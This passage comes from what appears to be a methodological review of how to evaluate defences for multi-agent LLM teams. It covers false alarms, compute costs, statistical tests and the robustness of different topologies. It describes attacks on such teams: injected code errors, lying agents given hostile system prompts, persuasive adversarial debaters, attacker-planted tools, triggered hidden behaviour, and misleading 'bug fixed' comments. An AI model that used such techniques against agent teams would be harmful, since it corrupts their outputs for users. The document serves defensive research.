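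q = loss without an attack ÷ (loss without an attack + gain under attack)

In the five-agent vote, muting an agent lowers accuracy by 4.6 points without an attack and raises it by 7.7 with one. The defence therefore raises overall accuracy only if more than 37.5% of questions are under attack, an attack rate few users would expect. The Challenger alone lost 1.6 points in clean runs and gained 27.4 under AutoTransform, so it would break even with 5.5% of tasks under attack. But its loss amounts to two or three tasks out of 164 and could be due to chance.

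Much of this loss comes from false alarms. Feng and Pan report that SentinelNet wrongly flags 8% to 13% of honest agents. In a team with five honest agents, that is roughly one false alarm every two debates. The harm depends on whether the defence issues a warning, ignores one message or removes the agent permanently.

*When Collaboration Becomes a Trigger* (2026) tests LATTE, a defence against agents with planted behaviour that stays hidden until the team's discussion passes a certain threshold. Once it does, undefended teams have an accuracy of at most 1%. LATTE raises this to between 69% and 90%, depending on the benchmark.

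In clean runs, 4.36% of correct responses crossed LATTE's alarm level. But LATTE excludes an agent permanently only after a streak of alarms, and this happened to at most 0.55% of correct responses on any benchmark. Before the hidden behaviour began, team accuracy stayed within 5 points of the undefended level. That limit is useful, but 5 points of accuracy across all ordinary questions would be a lot to give up for protection against a rare attack.

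A low false alarm rate on one kind of task may not carry over to another. *When Agents Go Rogue* reports a test in which AcMAS learned normal behaviour from common-sense questions and then monitored a team of agents on tasks with tools. It flagged every honest agent. Its false alarm rate fell to 7% only after the researchers added 300 normal runs of the new tasks to the original 100. If a user changed the team's tasks without adding such runs, AcMAS would "correct" agents that had nothing wrong with them.

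Defences also use time and computing power. SentinelNet makes a debate about 5% longer, not counting the training of its detector, which took more than 100,000 examples and eight high-end graphics processors. Feng and Pan note that the added computation grows with the square of the number of agents.

AcMAS's detector takes about 3 milliseconds per response, or 0.2% of the time the model spends writing it. Each correction takes another 185 milliseconds, or 12.4%. The correction time seems low for a method that has the agent answer again, since writing a new response at the same speed should take about as long as writing the original. The corrections in the timing test may have been much shorter than ordinary answers.

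A defence can also use many more tokens while adding little time. The randomized smoothing defence tested by Hu, Dong and colleagues sends each agent the same question several times with slightly altered numbers, discards the most extreme replies and averages the rest. The requests can run in parallel, so the user may wait little longer than for a single reply, but the number of requests and the bill grow in proportion to the number of repeats.

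### Defences that add another solver

Extra computing can also raise accuracy by itself. A defence that adds another agent, or has an agent try again, gives the team another chance to solve the problem, so accuracy under attack can rise even if the defence does nothing about the attacker.

Suppose the developer ignores security and adds two more honest agents of the same quality to the five-agent vote. The compromised agent still votes.

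| Team | No attack | One compromised agent | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents, no defence | 94.2% | 81.9% | 0% |
| Five agents, culprit always muted | 89.6% | 89.6% | 62.5% |
| Seven agents, no defence | 96.7% | 90.1% | 66.7% |

The two extra voters have a higher recovery fraction than a detector that never misses. Adding voters would help less in practice, because real models often make the same mistakes. But the comparison shows that a high recovery fraction doesn't prove a defence can recognise or resist an attack.

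If the defended team is more accurate than the original team even without an attack, as in the seven-agent team, that is a warning sign that some of the recovered accuracy comes from having extra voters rather than from resisting the attack. A small gain in clean runs doesn't rule this out. The extra voters add 2.5 points without an attack and 8.2 with one, because a team that already gets most questions right has less room to improve. Subtracting the clean gain from the gain under attack would still count 5.7 points from the extra voters as defence.

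This makes the Inspector's results hard to interpret. It raised accuracy without a faulty agent by only 0.2 points, from 76.2% to 76.4%. Under AutoTransform, however, the Inspector could have rewritten the faulty coder's programs from scratch. The team would then in effect have had a non-faulty coder again, and its accuracy should have returned to about 76%. The observed 74.4% fits that explanation as well as it fits an Inspector that finds and fixes specific errors.

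The explanation for the recovered accuracy matters to a developer deciding what to build, though it may not matter to a user who only wants working programs. If the Inspector mostly redoes the coder's work, the developer could run two coders and compare their programs, or remove the faulty coder. The Inspector would also be a valuable target for an attacker, since it can rewrite every message in the team. Huang and colleagues compromised only the coder in this experiment, so they measured accuracy only with an honest Inspector.

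Several other repairs include a new attempt at the problem. *PropGuard* (2026) traces harmful messages to the agent that first sent them. It then gives a language model the original task, that agent's work and the other agents' answers for reference, and tells it to write a clean replacement for the work. Zhou and colleagues replace suspected attackers with honest agents, which restores the original number of solvers.

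A defence may also bring in information that the team didn't have. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) studied how false claims spread among six agents answering factual questions. The defence checks claims against external sources, gives less weight to unreliable agents and isolates some of them. Accuracy rose from 81.2% to 86.7%. Looking up facts would probably help a team whether its mistakes came from an attacker or from the agents themselves, so we can't credit the whole gain to stopping the spread of false claims.

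Researchers can test whether extra computing explains the recovered accuracy by giving the undefended team the same extra resources. For the Inspector, the control would be a second coder that sees the same messages but isn't told to look for others' errors. For randomized smoothing, it would be the same number of repeated requests without the altered numbers. If the control recovers as much accuracy as the defence, the extra computing explains the result.

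Detection scores can't replace this control, because identifying the compromised agents doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In the LATTE experiments, G-Safeguard had the highest defended accuracy on GSM8K even though it was worse than LATTE at identifying those agents.

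## How many questions and runs does a comparison need?

Many of the differences described so far amount to only a few questions, and a team could gain or lose that many by luck. A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have written, and another such sample would give a slightly different score.

### The error in a single score

If a team answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true accuracy, which is what the team would score on an unlimited supply of similar questions. The range within 1.96 standard errors of the measured accuracy is a 95% confidence interval, which should contain the true accuracy in about 95% of such experiments.

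A team that solves 75% of HumanEval's 164 tasks has a standard error of 3.4 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of plus or minus 6.6 points. For a team that answers 90% of 60 questions correctly, the margin is 7.6 points. Halving a margin takes four times as many questions.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions next to every score. The standard error formula is unreliable for small benchmarks, though. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests and found that with 100 questions, the "95%" intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The problem is most obvious for scores of 0% or 100%. If a team gets all 60 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the team's true accuracy could be below 100%.

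Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which standard software can calculate. For 60 correct answers out of 60, the Wilson interval is 94.0% to 100%. For 54 out of 60, it is 79.8% to 95.3%. The simple formula gives a slightly higher range for 54 out of 60, 82.4% to 97.6%.

### Comparing answers question by question

Suppose a team under attack answers the same 200 questions with and without a defence.

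| | Right with defence | Wrong with defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without defence | 156 | 4 | 160 |
| Wrong without defence | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 172 | 28 | 200 |

Accuracy is 80% (±5.5 points) without the defence and 86% (±4.8 points) with it. The difference is 6 points, with a margin of error of 7.3 points if the two scores are treated as independent, so the defence might have no effect.

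But that margin allows for one version of the team getting easier questions, which can't have happened here because both versions answered the same ones. McNemar's test sets aside the 180 questions on which both versions did equally well and uses only the other 20. If the defence had no effect, each of those 20 would be equally likely to favour either version, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed 16 to 4 (the p-value) would be 1.2%. That is well below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The paired margin on the 6-point difference is 4.3 points.

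The two accuracies alone don't determine the p-value. If the split had been 26 to 14, the accuracies would still be 80% and 86%, but the p-value would be 8.1%. Researchers therefore need to publish the number of questions on which the two versions differ, or better, the result for every question.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, extends Miller's approach to comparisons of many pairs of models. For two typical models that each solve about half of HumanEval, the gap between their scores must reach 11 points to be significant if the scores are treated as unrelated, and 8 points if they are paired. Pairing the scores and averaging many answers to each question lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

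### What else changes between runs

A significant difference between two runs doesn't prove that the defence caused it. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a team of agents that suggests diagnoses for rare diseases. The study removed agents that act only after the diagnoses have been ranked, which should have left the ranking unchanged. In one rerun on 624 patients, the score still changed by 2.4 points (p = 0.063) because the ranking agent gave different answers the second time.

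In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), single coding agents attempted the same 500 tasks ten times. The same agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove this variation. Two runs at that setting began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". Only the second run solved the task.

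Small differences between runs can grow when agents depend on one another. *MANGO Arena* (2026) reports repeated runs of a simulated supply chain with identical prompts, settings and seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices). In one case, a measure of how much order swings increased along the chain went from 6.9 to 113.4 between runs.

The attack may also vary, since a language model playing the attacker can try different arguments each time. In *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), the attack success rate over three identical runs had an average standard deviation of 7.1 points. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) found about 4.5 points for attacks on teams of trading agents, even at temperature zero.

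The order in which an agent's tools are listed can affect whether an attack succeeds. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) tested single agents with a list of tools that included one from the attacker. A seed unrelated to the attack determined the order of the list. Changing the seed reversed up to 17% of the verdicts on whether an attack had succeeded, although the overall success rate moved by at most 5 percentage points because the changes partly cancelled out. Sorting the list in alphabetical rather than reverse alphabetical order raised one agent's attack success rate by 18.8 percentage points, because alphabetical order happened to put the attacker's tool first in that benchmark.

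Message order could similarly affect a judge that reads a team's answers. Bounite and Iklassov gave seven judge models the same evidence about 98 proposed actions in different orders. Six of the models changed their decisions on 17% to 91% of the actions.

An experiment may fix some settings for a whole run, such as a random topology or the choice of compromised agent. Suppose a chain of five agents answers 80% of questions correctly when any of the first four is compromised, and none when the last is compromised. Its average accuracy over the five positions is 64%. An experimenter who picks one position at random for the whole run will measure about 80% or 0%, however many questions there are. Picking a position at random for each of 200 questions gives about 64%, with a margin of 6.7 points. Assigning exactly 40 questions to each position lowers the margin to 5.0 points.

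*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of how opinions converge in groups of agents, used three seeds, each of which fixed the order of the agents, the random graphs connecting them and the sampling. It had 36 combinations of model, topic and seed. The paper acknowledges that these are not independent and that its confidence intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

A better design uses the same random settings with and without the defence. Bounite and Iklassov did this for a "sandwich" defence, which repeats the user's task after every tool result. In single runs with two different seeds, the defence had lowered one agent's attack success rate by 4.5 and 1.8 points. They then drew eight new sets of random tool orders and ran the agent with and without the defence on each. The defence lowered the rate all eight times, by 4.8 points on average. If it had no effect, the probability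 that all eight differences have the same sign would be 2/2⁸, or 0.8%. Correcting for the testing of two agents raised the p-value to 1.6%.

### Repeated runs are not new questions

If a team answers 200 questions five times each and gets the same 160 right every time, the last four runs add no information, and the margin is 5.5 points, the same as after one run. Putting n = 1,000 into the formula would give a margin of 2.5 points, which is too small because the 1,000 answers are not independent.

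The remedy is to cluster by question. The experimenter averages each question's results over its runs, then calculates the standard error from the 200 averages. Miller shows what repetition can achieve by splitting the variance of the score into two parts:

variance = (variance between questions + variance within a question ÷ runs) ÷ questions

Extra runs reduce only the variance within each question. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two runs per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise, because that changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between questions.

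Pooling every run can produce a large sample from only a few tasks. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks on agents succeeded 26.9% of the time with no user and 41.1% with a simulated user. Each figure covers 1,960 trials, but all come from 14 models attempting the same 35 tasks. The margin of error on the 41.1% would be 2.2 points if the trials were independent, and 16 points if every trial of a task ended the same way. The paper's significance test treats the trials as independent. The increase may well be real, since both conditions used the same tasks, but a test clustered by task would be more convincing.

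Calculating an interval from the averages of whole runs solves a different problem. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) ran a four-agent pipeline three times on the same tasks. During one attack, the agent that reviews requests wrongly blocked 49.1% of the safe ones. The interval calculated from the three runs is 28.1% to 70.0%. It is this wide partly because, with only three runs, the standard error is multiplied by 4.3 instead of 1.96.

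That interval covers variation between runs but not the choice of tasks. Under another attack, the undefended pipeline carried out all 24 unsafe tasks in every run. An interval based on the three runs would have zero width, even though 24 other tasks might have given a different result.

Questions can also be related to one another. The section on benchmarks suggested testing for memorization with new versions of old maths problems, but ten versions of one problem are not ten independent problems. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how much the score on 100 GSM-Symbolic problems varied between random selections. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 when they came from ten. If the correlation between versions is 0.74, as Qiu estimates, the formula for correlated voters implies that ten versions from each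 of ten templates are worth about 13 unrelated problems. The experimenter should therefore cluster by template.

### The error in a recovery fraction

A recovery fraction divides one difference by another, and both are uncertain. Suppose the team in the table answers 180 of the 200 questions correctly with no attack. Under attack it answers 20 fewer correctly, and the defence restores a net 12, so the recovery fraction is 12/20, or 60%.

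No simple formula for the standard error of an average applies to such a ratio, but the bootstrap does. A computer draws 200 questions at random from the original 200, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear twice and others not at all. Each question brings its clean, attacked and defended results with it. The computer calculates the recovery fraction for the new set and repeats the process, typically 10,000 times. A few of the draws might look like this:

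| | Clean | Attacked | Defended | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 180 | 160 | 172 | 12/20 = 60% |
| One draw | 178 | 163 | 171 | 8/15 = 53% |
| Another | 183 | 158 | 176 | 18/25 = 72% |
| Another | 181 | 166 | 170 | 4/15 = 27% |

The 95% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. Its width depends on which questions the clean team got right. Suppose the clean team got right 154 of the 156 questions that the attacked team gets right with or without the defence, all 4 that the attacked team gets right only without the defence, 13 of the 16 that it gets right only with the defence, and 9 of the 24 that it gets wrong either way. The interval then runs from about 20% to 100%. McNemar's test gave good evidence that this defence helps, but the interval is too wide to show whether the defence recovers a fifth of the damage or all of it.

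The same team's retention ratio is 95.6%, with an interval from about 91% to 100%. The ratio looks far more precise only because its denominator is 180 right answers rather than a loss of 20.

Resampling has to keep each question's clean, attacked and defended results together. Drawing them separately would lose the pairing and widen the interval to roughly −25% to 140%. Multiple runs of the same question should stay together too. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents' memories, resamples whole cases with all their related queries.

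Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages and reserves it for more complicated calculations such as this one. However, Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were also too narrow on small benchmarks. In Qiu's tests with ten templates, intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score only 85% of the time. After a weak attack, the recovery fraction is unstable anyway, so it is better to report the loss and the gain separately, each with its own interval.

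### Getting it right every time

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a team is dependable. A team with 80% accuracy might always get the same 80% of questions right, or it might have an 80% chance on every question. The chance that it answers a randomly chosen question correctly five times in a row is 80% in the first case and 33% in the second.

Researchers call this measure pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed. If a team succeeds in c of m runs on a question, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all m. With eight successes in ten runs and k = 5, that is 56/252, or 22%. Raising 0.8 to the fifth power would give 33%, but that method overestimates pass^k on average because 0.8 is itself an estimate from only ten runs. The final score is the average of the estimates for all questions.

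Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, while a stricter measure is the chance that all k succeed. One coding agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' study solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five.

For security, pass^k is usually the more relevant of the two, since an attacker who can try five times needs to succeed only once. Aleksandrov and colleagues report it alongside the attack success rate. But repeating one fixed attack measures only how often the team fails by chance, and an attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often.

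### Many defences, many benchmarks

A paper that tests six defences on six benchmarks makes 36 comparisons with the undefended team. If none of the defences worked and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be 84%. Comparing the defences with one another adds many more tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the number of pairs among K systems as K(K − 1)/2, so ten defences make 45 pairs on each benchmark.

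Holm's correction, which Bounite and Iklassov use, keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. With 36 tests, the researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35 and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. The correction works even when the tests share questions. The p-value of 1.2% from the McNemar example would not be significant if it were the smallest of 36, because it would have to be below 0.14%. *evalci* (2026) reanalyses a public comparison of models and reports that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after a correction of this kind.

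Picking the defence with the highest score also exaggerates how good it is. If six defences are equally effective and each score has an independent random error of 2 points, the best score will be about 2.5 points too high on average. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a defence on one set of questions and measuring it on another.

### Choosing the numbers in advance

Miller recommends calculating how many questions an experiment needs before running it. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the 5% level, the formula is

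questions = 7.85 × v ÷ d²

where v is the variance of the difference between the two systems' scores on a question. In the McNemar example, the two versions differ on 10% of questions and v is about 0.096. Detecting a 6-point difference therefore takes about 210 questions, and a 3-point difference at the same rate of disagreement takes about 860. Miller's own example, with a slightly larger v, needs 969 questions for 3 points and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

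If the total number of answers is fixed, new questions help more than repeated answers to the same questions, because they reduce both parts of the variance. Repeats become useful when no more questions are available. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation between runs, nine runs of each agent are enough to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 are enough to detect a 1-point improvement. These figures apply when every run uses the same 500 tasks. Wang notes that variation between runs is the only noise that matters if we care only about the questions tested, but usually we want to know how a system would do on others like them.

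If each version of a team runs HumanEval once, at the same 10% rate of disagreement, the comparison can reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more. If the comparison is one of 36 and has to meet Holm's strictest threshold, the smallest difference it can reliably detect rises to nearly 10 points.

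## Which team designs keep their accuracy?

With margins this wide, only large differences between team designs are meaningful. Experiments with faulty agents have found a few. In one study, teams that pass work from one agent to the next lost about four times as much accuracy as teams in which a senior agent directs or compares the others' work. Several research groups have written programs that design a team's topology automatically, and they report that the resulting teams lose little accuracy under attack. The scores of the best of these designs differ by one to three questions.

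### Lines, flat teams and hierarchies

Huang and colleagues tested six existing systems with their AutoTransform and AutoInject attacks, and sorted the systems by how messages pass between agents. In a linear team, each agent hands its work to the next. In a flat team, all the agents talk to one another. A hierarchical team combines one-way reports or instructions with discussion, as when two debaters argue with each other and a judge decides.

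| System | Structure | Agents | Faulty agent | Agent that gives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | 5 | Code engineer | Test engineer |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 3 | Coder | Tester |
| Camel | Flat | 2 | Assistant | "User" (gives the assistant instructions) |
| SPP | Flat | 2 to 5 | Programmer | AI assistant |
| MAD | Hierarchical | 3 | Debater | Judge |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 4 | Solver | Critic |

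The teams wrote programs for HumanEval, answered 50 maths questions with hidden traps, translated 100 sentences that are hard to translate without common sense, and judged which chatbot answer was better in each of 80 pairs. Self-collaboration and SPP did only the programming tasks. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| | Linear | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no attack | 55.6 | 54.4 | 53.0 |
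| GPT-3.5, AutoTransform | 38.2 | 43.9 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5, AutoInject | 38.3 | 40.3 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o, no attack | 67.2 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o, AutoTransform | 30.1 | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| GPT-4o, AutoInject | 44.1 | 60.5 | 64.0 |
| Average loss | 23.7 | 10.5 | 5.5 |

The three structures were almost equally accurate without an attack, so the gaps under attack don't come from one structure being better at the work. The structures also ranked in the same order for both models and both attacks.

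The paper's abstract gives the accuracy loss for hierarchical teams as 5.5%, but its conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for the same experiment. The 5.5 is the average loss in points across both models and both attacks. The other two figures match the losses of the GPT-3.5 teams alone, divided by their score without an attack (6.43/53.00 and 4.88/53.00).

The averages slightly favour hierarchies because programming, the task that suffered most from the attacks, makes up 25% of the hierarchical average but 40% of the linear and flat averages. These shares assume that each system's score on each task counts once, which is the only way the paper's totals by structure and by task agree. The hierarchical average then contains eight scores and the linear and flat averages contain five each, with two programming scores in each average.

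The paper gives enough detail to correct this for AutoInject with GPT-3.5. If all four tasks count equally, the linear loss shrinks from 17.4 points to 14.4 and the flat loss from 14.1 to 9.7, while the hierarchical loss stays at 4.9. Linear teams still lose the most and hierarchical teams the least, but the gap between flat and hierarchical teams is only about half as large.

On the three other tasks, MetaGPT was the only linear system tested and Camel the only flat one. The six systems also differ in their prompts, roles and number of agents, so structure is only one possible reason for the gaps.

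### Why a second solver helps

The programming results for each system show more clearly what protects a team. This table shows how many of the 164 HumanEval tasks the GPT-3.5 teams solved when AutoInject added either semantic errors (the code runs but does the wrong thing) or syntax errors (the code breaks the rules of the language).

| System | Structure | No attack | Errors of meaning | Errors of syntax |
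|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | 82 | 44 | 48 |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 125 | 67 | 124 |
| Camel | Flat | 102 | 48 | 70 |
| SPP | Flat | 107 | 57 | 47 |
| MAD | Hierarchical | 102 | 88 | 110 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 119 | 81 | 71 |

Errors of meaning made AgentVerse lose 38 tasks, as many as the linear MetaGPT, while MAD lost only 14. MAD therefore accounts for most of the hierarchical advantage on these tasks. Unlike a line of specialists, it has a second agent doing the same job as the faulty one. Huang and colleagues similarly attribute the advantage to the senior agent seeing several versions of the answer, which makes it easier to recover from one agent's error.

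Teams with different designs can be equally accurate. Suppose a chain has a coder that writes a correct program 80% of the time and a tester that repairs 40% of the wrong programs. The chain solves 88% of tasks (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.40). Suppose a second team has two such coders, which err independently, and a judge that picks the correct program 75% of the time when only one is correct. This team also solves 88% (0.64 + 0.32 × 0.75).

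If one coder is always wrong, the chain's accuracy falls to 40%, because it depends entirely on the tester's repairs. The accuracy of the team with two coders falls only to 60%, because the judge often has a correct program to choose. The two designs are equally accurate in an ordinary test but differ by 20 points under attack.

Under a heavier attack, with errors in 60% of the lines of every message from the faulty agent, MAD still solved 47.4% of the tasks. AgentVerse solved 37.8%, and the other four systems solved between 6.7% and 18.3%.

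Self-collaboration is a chain, the structure that did worst overall, yet it lost only one task to syntax errors. It runs its code through a compiler, which rejects broken syntax. A compiler can't check whether a working program does what the user asked, and the team lost 58 tasks to errors of meaning.

Agents that only read code are easier to fool. In one of the paper's examples, an agent detected a bug but accepted the same faulty code when it included a comment saying the bug had been fixed. The researchers found that such comments could mislead all six systems.

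### An honest agent at the top

In the main experiments, the faulty agent never gave the final result, so MAD's judge was never faulty. A hierarchy with a faulty judge might well do worse than a flat team. The test of Camel and MetaGPT described earlier is consistent with this, since faults in the agents that assign work did slightly more damage than faults in the agents that carry it out.

Huang and colleagues also tested AgentVerse with two faulty agents at once, on the 50 maths questions. With no faults, the team got 14 right. Under AutoInject, it got 10 right with only the solver faulty, 7 with the solver and critic faulty, and 6 with the solver and planner faulty. Under AutoTransform, the corresponding scores were 8, 7 and 1. The score of 1 suggests that a bad plan can ruin the work of every agent that follows it, although adding a second faulty agent lowered the scores by only one to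 seven questions.

The researchers then compared two four-agent teams that differed mainly in topology. In the star, one leader coordinated three workers. In the complete graph, all the agents exchanged answers with each other. The star team answered 18 of the 50 maths questions correctly without an attack, 15 under AutoTransform and 14 under AutoInject. The complete-graph team answered 14, 10 and 8 correctly, respectively.

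The test mostly shows that the star was better at these questions, though the paper treats it as confirmation that a leader limits the spread of errors. The star was already four questions ahead of the complete graph before the attack, and it lost only one or two fewer questions when attacked.

Hierarchical teams also kept more of their accuracy than the other designs with other backbone models. With Llama-3.1-70B, they lost 9.2 points under AutoTransform, compared with 37.8 for flat teams and 61.9 for linear ones. Under AutoInject, hierarchical teams lost 20.5 points, linear teams 35.1 and flat teams 40.2, so whether flat or linear teams did worse depended on the attack.

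### Mistakes and arguments

Debate was the most robust design in these experiments, but other researchers have found it fragile. In the study by Amayuelas and colleagues discussed earlier, one adversary among three debaters lowered accuracy by 10 to nearly 40 points.

A difference between the attacks may explain this. An agent under AutoInject stays honest and doesn't argue for the mistakes in its messages, while the adversary in the other study tries to persuade. According to Huang and colleagues, that study's main finding is that the adversary's skill at persuasion is crucial to the attack. A judge comparing two programs may easily notice a random bug in one and still accept a well-argued wrong answer. MAD's results are therefore good evidence that debate stays accurate with a careless agent, but much weaker evidence that it does so with a dishonest one.

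More discussion didn't help the teams recover from mistakes either. Without injected errors, Camel's two agents spoke for an average of 9.3 rounds on tasks they solved and 9.8 on tasks they failed. With injected errors, they averaged 8.9 rounds on solved tasks and 11.6 on failed ones.

The errors sometimes raised scores. Across the six systems and both backbone models, AutoInject raised the score in 10 of 36 combinations of system, task and model, and AutoTransform did so in one of 36. MAD accounts for six of these 11 gains. Huang and colleagues suggest that two debaters running on the same model can get stuck repeating themselves, and that an obvious error breaks the loop.

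The largest reported gain is 12.1%, for MAD with GPT-3.5 on the 80 pairs of chatbot answers. This would fit a relative gain, from 33 correct judgements to 37, which is small enough to be luck. It can't mean 12.1 percentage points, because each pair is worth 1.25 points and 12.1 is not a multiple of 1.25.

### Why programming seems to suffer most

Averaged over both models and both attacks, teams lost 22.6 points on programming, 9.9 on maths, 5.4 on judging chatbot answers and 4.7 on translation. Huang and colleagues conclude that tasks with strict standards of correctness are more sensitive to faulty agents. One wrong line can break a program, while a clumsy phrase only makes a translation slightly worse.

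The scoring exaggerates the differences between tasks. Before any attack, the GPT-3.5 teams scored 30.1% on maths and 64.7% on programming, so they had much less to lose on maths. As a share of the original score, the average loss was about 31% on programming and 24% on maths, much closer together than 22.6 and 9.9.

Translation is scored with BLEURT, an automatic measure of how close a translation is to a reference. A wrong translation can share most of its wording with the right one, so a loss of 4.7 BLEURT points may hide a larger increase in the share of mistranslated sentences.

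The maths results are also the least certain. There are only 50 questions, so each counts for two percentage points, and a single score of 30% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Averaging over systems and attacks reduces this uncertainty only partly, because they all use the same 50 questions.

Accuracy also depends on how the errors are distributed. Under a mild attack that altered a fifth of the faulty agent's messages and a fifth of the lines in each, average accuracy was 60.6%. Doubling either share lowered it to about 53%. Tripling the share of altered messages lowered it to 47.5%, while tripling the share of altered lines lowered it only to 53.8%. The paper's conclusion that frequent errors do more harm than dense ones therefore depends on the heavier attacks, where dense errors became easier for the other agents to notice.

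### One liar in the team

The systems described so far have a fixed structure. Other researchers let a program choose the topology, and many of them test its robustness with a method they credit to GPTSwarm (2024), the automatically tuned team mentioned earlier. They give one agent a hostile system prompt (the standing instructions that define its role) and compare the team's accuracy on MMLU before and after.

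*G-Designer* starts with the agents connected in a simple chain. It turns the question and the description of each agent's role into lists of numbers, and a small neural network uses these to determine which agents exchange messages. The network learns from 40 or 80 practice questions, with a reward when the team answers correctly.

*Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called EIB-Learner. It trains one network to imitate how messages travel along a chain and another to imitate how they travel in a complete graph, then combines the two networks' outputs for each question.

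*GoAgent* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) assembles teams from ready-made groups, such as a solver paired with a checker. An older method, ARG-Designer, builds a team one agent at a time. *RADAR* also builds its topology in steps and is designed to avoid connections that would give an agent the same information twice.

All four papers use the same 153 MMLU questions or a set of the same size, so the losses are easy to convert.

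| Paper | Backbone model | Liars | Loss of its own design | Losses of other designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *G-Designer* | GPT-4 | 1 of 5 | 0.3 points (under 1 question) | GPTSwarm 0.3 (under 1); DyLAN 6.2 (9 or 10); AutoGen 9.9 (15); simple designs such as a chain or complete graph, up to 11.0 (17) |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1 of 6 | 1.24 points (2 questions) | Simple designs such as a chain or tree, up to 11.8 (18) |
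| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1 | 1.96 points (3 questions) | "Sharp performance drops" for G-Designer and ARG-Designer |
| *RADAR* | GPT-4o-mini | 2 of 5 | Almost none | ARG-Designer 1.05 (under 2); complete graph up to 4.47 (7) |

In each paper, the design it introduces is the most robust or ties for first. The results also conflict between papers. G-Designer and ARG-Designer both drop sharply in *GoAgent*, but G-Designer loses less than one question in its own paper, and ARG-Designer loses fewer than two in *RADAR*, with twice as many liars. By these numbers, ARG-Designer did better in *RADAR* than GoAgent did in its own test.

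Three of *GoAgent*'s authors also created ARG-Designer, so the paper's poor result for ARG-Designer is unlikely to come from tuning the new method carefully and running its rival with default settings, as researchers sometimes do.

The bigger losses are probably real. If an attack turns 22 right answers wrong and 5 wrong answers right, for a net loss of 17, the chance of a split at least that uneven without a true effect is about 0.15%. A net loss of seven is less certain, because the chance is 1.6% if seven answers turn wrong and none turn right, but 9.2% if ten turn wrong and three turn right. For a net loss of three, the chance is at least 25%.

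The test can therefore separate a bad design from a good one, but it can't rank the good ones. If the attack changes 10% of each team's answers, reliably distinguishing a 0.3-point loss from a 1.96-point loss would take about 5,700 questions. MMLU has that many, but running several large teams on all 5,700 would be expensive.

### Why the same design gets different results

A team's performance depends partly on its backbone model. Without an attack, G-Designer scores 84.5% on MMLU with GPT-4 in its own paper, 86.9% with GPT-4o in the study by Shen and colleagues, and 80.4% with GPT-4o-mini in *RADAR*. On a weaker model, the lying agent may follow its hostile prompt less reliably, the honest agents may resist the attack less well, or both. None of these papers tested the lying agent on one fixed model while changing the honest agents' model.

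Chen and colleagues presumably took some of the clean scores in *GoAgent* from the earlier study by Shen and colleagues. The two papers share 12 methods, and 71 of the 72 clean scores for those methods are identical to two decimal places, while the other differs by 0.03 points. New runs would almost never match so closely. If Chen and colleagues measured accuracy under attack in new runs, part of any drop could come from other differences between the two sets of runs.

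The number of corrupted agents is also unclear. In *GoAgent*, a single call to a language model can play every role in a group, and a typical team has fewer than three groups. A hostile prompt for "a single agent" might therefore corrupt one role or a whole group, which could be half the team.

Accuracy losses are harder to compare when designs choose their own members. *RADAR* reports that ARG-Designer's teams average 3.8 agents and vary a lot in size, while G-Designer's nearly always have five. Two liars are a larger share of a small team, but a method that leaves agents out might also leave out a liar. In that case, a low loss would reflect the liar's absence. Researchers can check for this by counting how often the liar took part.

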